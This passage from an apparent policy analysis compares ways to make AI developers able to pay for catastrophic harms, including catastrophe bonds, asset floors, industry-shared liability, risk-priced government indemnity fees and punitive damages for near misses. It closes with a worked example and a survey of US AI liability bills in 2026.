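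A catastrophe bond sets capital aside in advance, but it works like insurance rather than an asset requirement. The capital belongs to investors, who cannot recover it from the developer as a surety could. The developer therefore has a reason to be careful only if care lowers the coupon it pays. Under the proposal, independent auditors would score each developer's safety practices, and developers with worse scores would pay a higher coupon. This again depends on the auditors being able to observe care.

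The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, together they could support between $350 million and $500 million of coverage. The article suggests coverage could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The bonds would be expensive for small developers, but their high price could also strongly reward precautions. Suppose precautions cut the chance of losing the whole fund from 2% to 1% a year, and investors kept demanding the same multiple of their expected loss. The coupon on a $500 million bond would fall by $25 million to $35 million a year, although expected payouts would fall by only $5 million.

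With a bond, the money for victims would already be set aside, so they would not have to worry about an insurer going bankrupt. But a $20 billion bond would need $20 billion of investors' money, while an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies. Investors would also probably lose their money just as AI shares were falling. The article suggests that they could offset this by betting against technology stocks.

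The contract must also define what counts as a disaster. It could pay out when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, which is fast, but the payout may not match the harm. It could also pay out when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness across the others.

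#### The missing proposal for a capital floor

Trout mentions letting developers hold a minimum amount of assets instead of buying insurance only in a parenthesis, and rejects it because it would lose most of the benefits of insurance. An asset minimum would not bring in an outsider to check the developer or make overconfident managers more realistic. Weil, Friedman and AI Frontiers do not develop the idea either.

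This leaves basic questions open, such as whether a regulator should count cash a developer owes its computing suppliers, or let a surety's promise replace cash as Texas did. In rejecting a floor, Trout also assumes that insurers can do something useful. If they cannot observe precautions, then in Shavell's model an asset requirement is sometimes better.

### Harm beyond what insurers can pay

Friedman models shared residual liability on the state funds through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor. If a developer with $1 billion caused $20 billion of harm, it would pay its entire $1 billion, and the other developers would owe the remaining $19 billion. A developer with a 30% share would pay $5.7 billion.

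The developer that caused the disaster would lose everything with or without this rule, so the rule does not directly make it more careful. Any improvement would have to come from the other developers, who would have a reason to watch it. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, share technical tools and perhaps form a mutual, and proposes an antitrust exemption to make this easier. The rule therefore depends on whether competitors can observe and influence each other's precautions.

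Friedman would set each developer's share with a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue. These factors measure the scale of a developer's work better than the care it takes. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share, although it might have to help pay for fewer disasters at other companies if they copied its methods.

Friedman also worries about bankrupting a developer that might be close to a safety breakthrough, or whose assets a less careful company might buy. To avoid this, the rule could make others start paying before the developer runs out of money. But if they paid all damages above $10 billion, a developer with $150 billion would have only $10 billion at stake in a larger disaster. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans, which would restore much of the developer's incentive to prevent disasters if it really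 had to repay them.

Pooling the industry's money would not cover the worst disasters. On the rough figures used earlier, Anthropic and the four largest technology companies could together pay about $1.4 trillion, or 9% of a $16 trillion loss.

#### A fee for government indemnity

Trout's 2024 proposal for uninsurable risks works more like Shavell's tax equal to expected harm. Before each large training run, a developer would pay the government a fee that reflected the risk, and the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. A 0.01% chance of a $16 trillion disaster would justify a fee of $1.6 billion. A rich developer could pay the fee in advance, though it could not pay $16 trillion in damages.

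The government would need to know the probability, so Trout proposes a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will say, and they earn a bonus if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicts that 20% will choose an answer and 30% do, those who chose it earn the bonus. In theory, a respondent who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

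Developers would want low estimates to reduce their fees. Trout would therefore ensure that most respondents were independent and could exclude a developer's own answer when setting its fee. The survey would let developers give risk estimates based on their private information without disclosing that information.

The method rewards experts for honest answers, but honest experts can all be wrong for the same reason. A tenfold overestimate would turn a $1.6 billion fee into a $16 billion one. The fee might also fail to reward developers for taking care. Trout criticizes the government's old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's power output. But Trout's own sample survey question is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power, and the fee would depend on that amount. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, the fee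 would discourage large training runs without making them safer.

Trout proposes spending part of the revenue on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more public money to projects with more contributors.

#### Damages for near misses

Weil would instead use punitive damages, which courts add to the compensation victims receive. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the larger risk it had taken.

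Damages for near misses work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $16 trillion disaster, damages of $16 billion each would cover the expected loss. With only ten, they would have to be $1.6 trillion each, which no developer could pay. Trout also doubts that courts could estimate the risks consistently, and thinks such damages might be unconstitutional.

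### A $20 billion requirement for a rich and a poor developer

Suppose a disaster would cost $200 billion and has a 0.2% chance of happening each year. A precaution that costs $10 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $200 million of expected harm a year. One developer has $150 billion that victims could collect, and another has $1 billion. The law requires each to have $20 billion available. If the requirement takes the form of compulsory insurance, a developer's own assets count towards the $20 billion.

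The rich developer takes the precaution without any law, because the precaution reduces its expected loss by $150 million. It already has $20 billion, so neither requirement affects it. The table shows the results for the poor developer. The yearly cost includes the precaution, the premium and the expected loss of its own assets.

| Rule | Yearly cost to the poor developer | Takes the precaution? |
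|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $2 million | No |
| Capital floor | Cannot operate unless it raises $19 billion | Only if it raises the money |
| Insurance at a fair price, care observed | $30 million | Yes |
| Insurance at a fair price, care not observed | $40 million | No |
| Insurance at 6% to 10% of the limit | Premium of $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion, which it cannot pay | Cannot operate |

At a fair price, insurance has the advantages Shavell's model predicts. The poor developer can stay in business, and it takes the precaution if the insurer observes its care. But the requirement covers only a tenth of the possible harm. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $20 million a year, so the developer would reject it if it cost $50 million, even though society would gain $200 million.

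At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, an insurance requirement would exclude the poor developer just as a capital floor would. Those quotes were for much smaller policies, and the price per dollar of coverage might be lower for a larger one, if insurers would sell it at all. Raising capital would probably not be cheaper. Investors who gave the developer $19 billion to hold for victims would run the same risk as investors in catastrophe bonds. If they wanted the same return of 10% to 14% a year, the money would cost the developer $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion annually.

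Weil argues that a developer that cannot afford its premium should slow down or change direction, which is right if the premium reflects the real risk. A premium of 6% to 10% is 60 to 100 times the fair price for a careful developer in this example. If insurers charge that much because disasters are that likely, keeping the developer out is probably good for society. But if they charge it because they know very little about the risk, they may exclude a developer whose work is worth the risk.

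A smaller policy would be more affordable. For $500 million of coverage, the poor developer might pay $30 million a year if it took the precaution and $60 million if it did not. That discount would be enough to make the developer take the precaution. But halving the risk would reduce the insurer's own expected claims by only $500,000, so the insurer would spend little on checking that the precaution was in place.

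Requiring the rich developer to buy coverage regardless of its assets could make it less careful. A $20 billion policy would cover the full cost of a $20 billion accident, so if the insurer could not observe the precaution, the developer would save nothing by taking it. With a $2 billion policy, the developer would still have to pay $18 billion itself, and the precaution would save it $18 million a year. Trout's lower figure therefore leaves rich developers more reason to be careful, though it would do little to make poor ones pay for the harm they might cause.

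### Laws and bills in late 2026

As of December 2026, no American law in force or pending bill appears to require AI developers to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. The closest bill may be the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organizations. Weil says an amendment could connect this system to insurance.

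Other federal proposals concern safety duties and lawsuits. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks.

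California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Connecticut has created a pilot program for verification organizations, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.

Some state bills would reduce liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If such a bill became law, an insurance requirement would achieve little, because insurers would have few damages to pay and little reason to monitor developers.

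The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states to adopt, would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, disrupt critical infrastructure or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. It would not require developers to carry insurance or hold minimum assets, so it would greatly increase a poor developer's liability but do little to increase its ability to pay.

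However, the model bill would let victims collect from any frontier developer that contributed to the dangerous model. If a poor developer adapted a rich developer's model, the rich one might have to pay for all the damage. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. These rules would give rich developers a reason to consider who might use their models and how, even if those users could not pay damages.

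The Trump administration has preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that it is unsettled whether developers are responsible for harm their models contribute to and how far users share the blame. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways counterproductive, and that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' precautions in advance. Clearer liability would help insurers set premiums, but a developer with $1 billion in assets would still have no more than that to lose.
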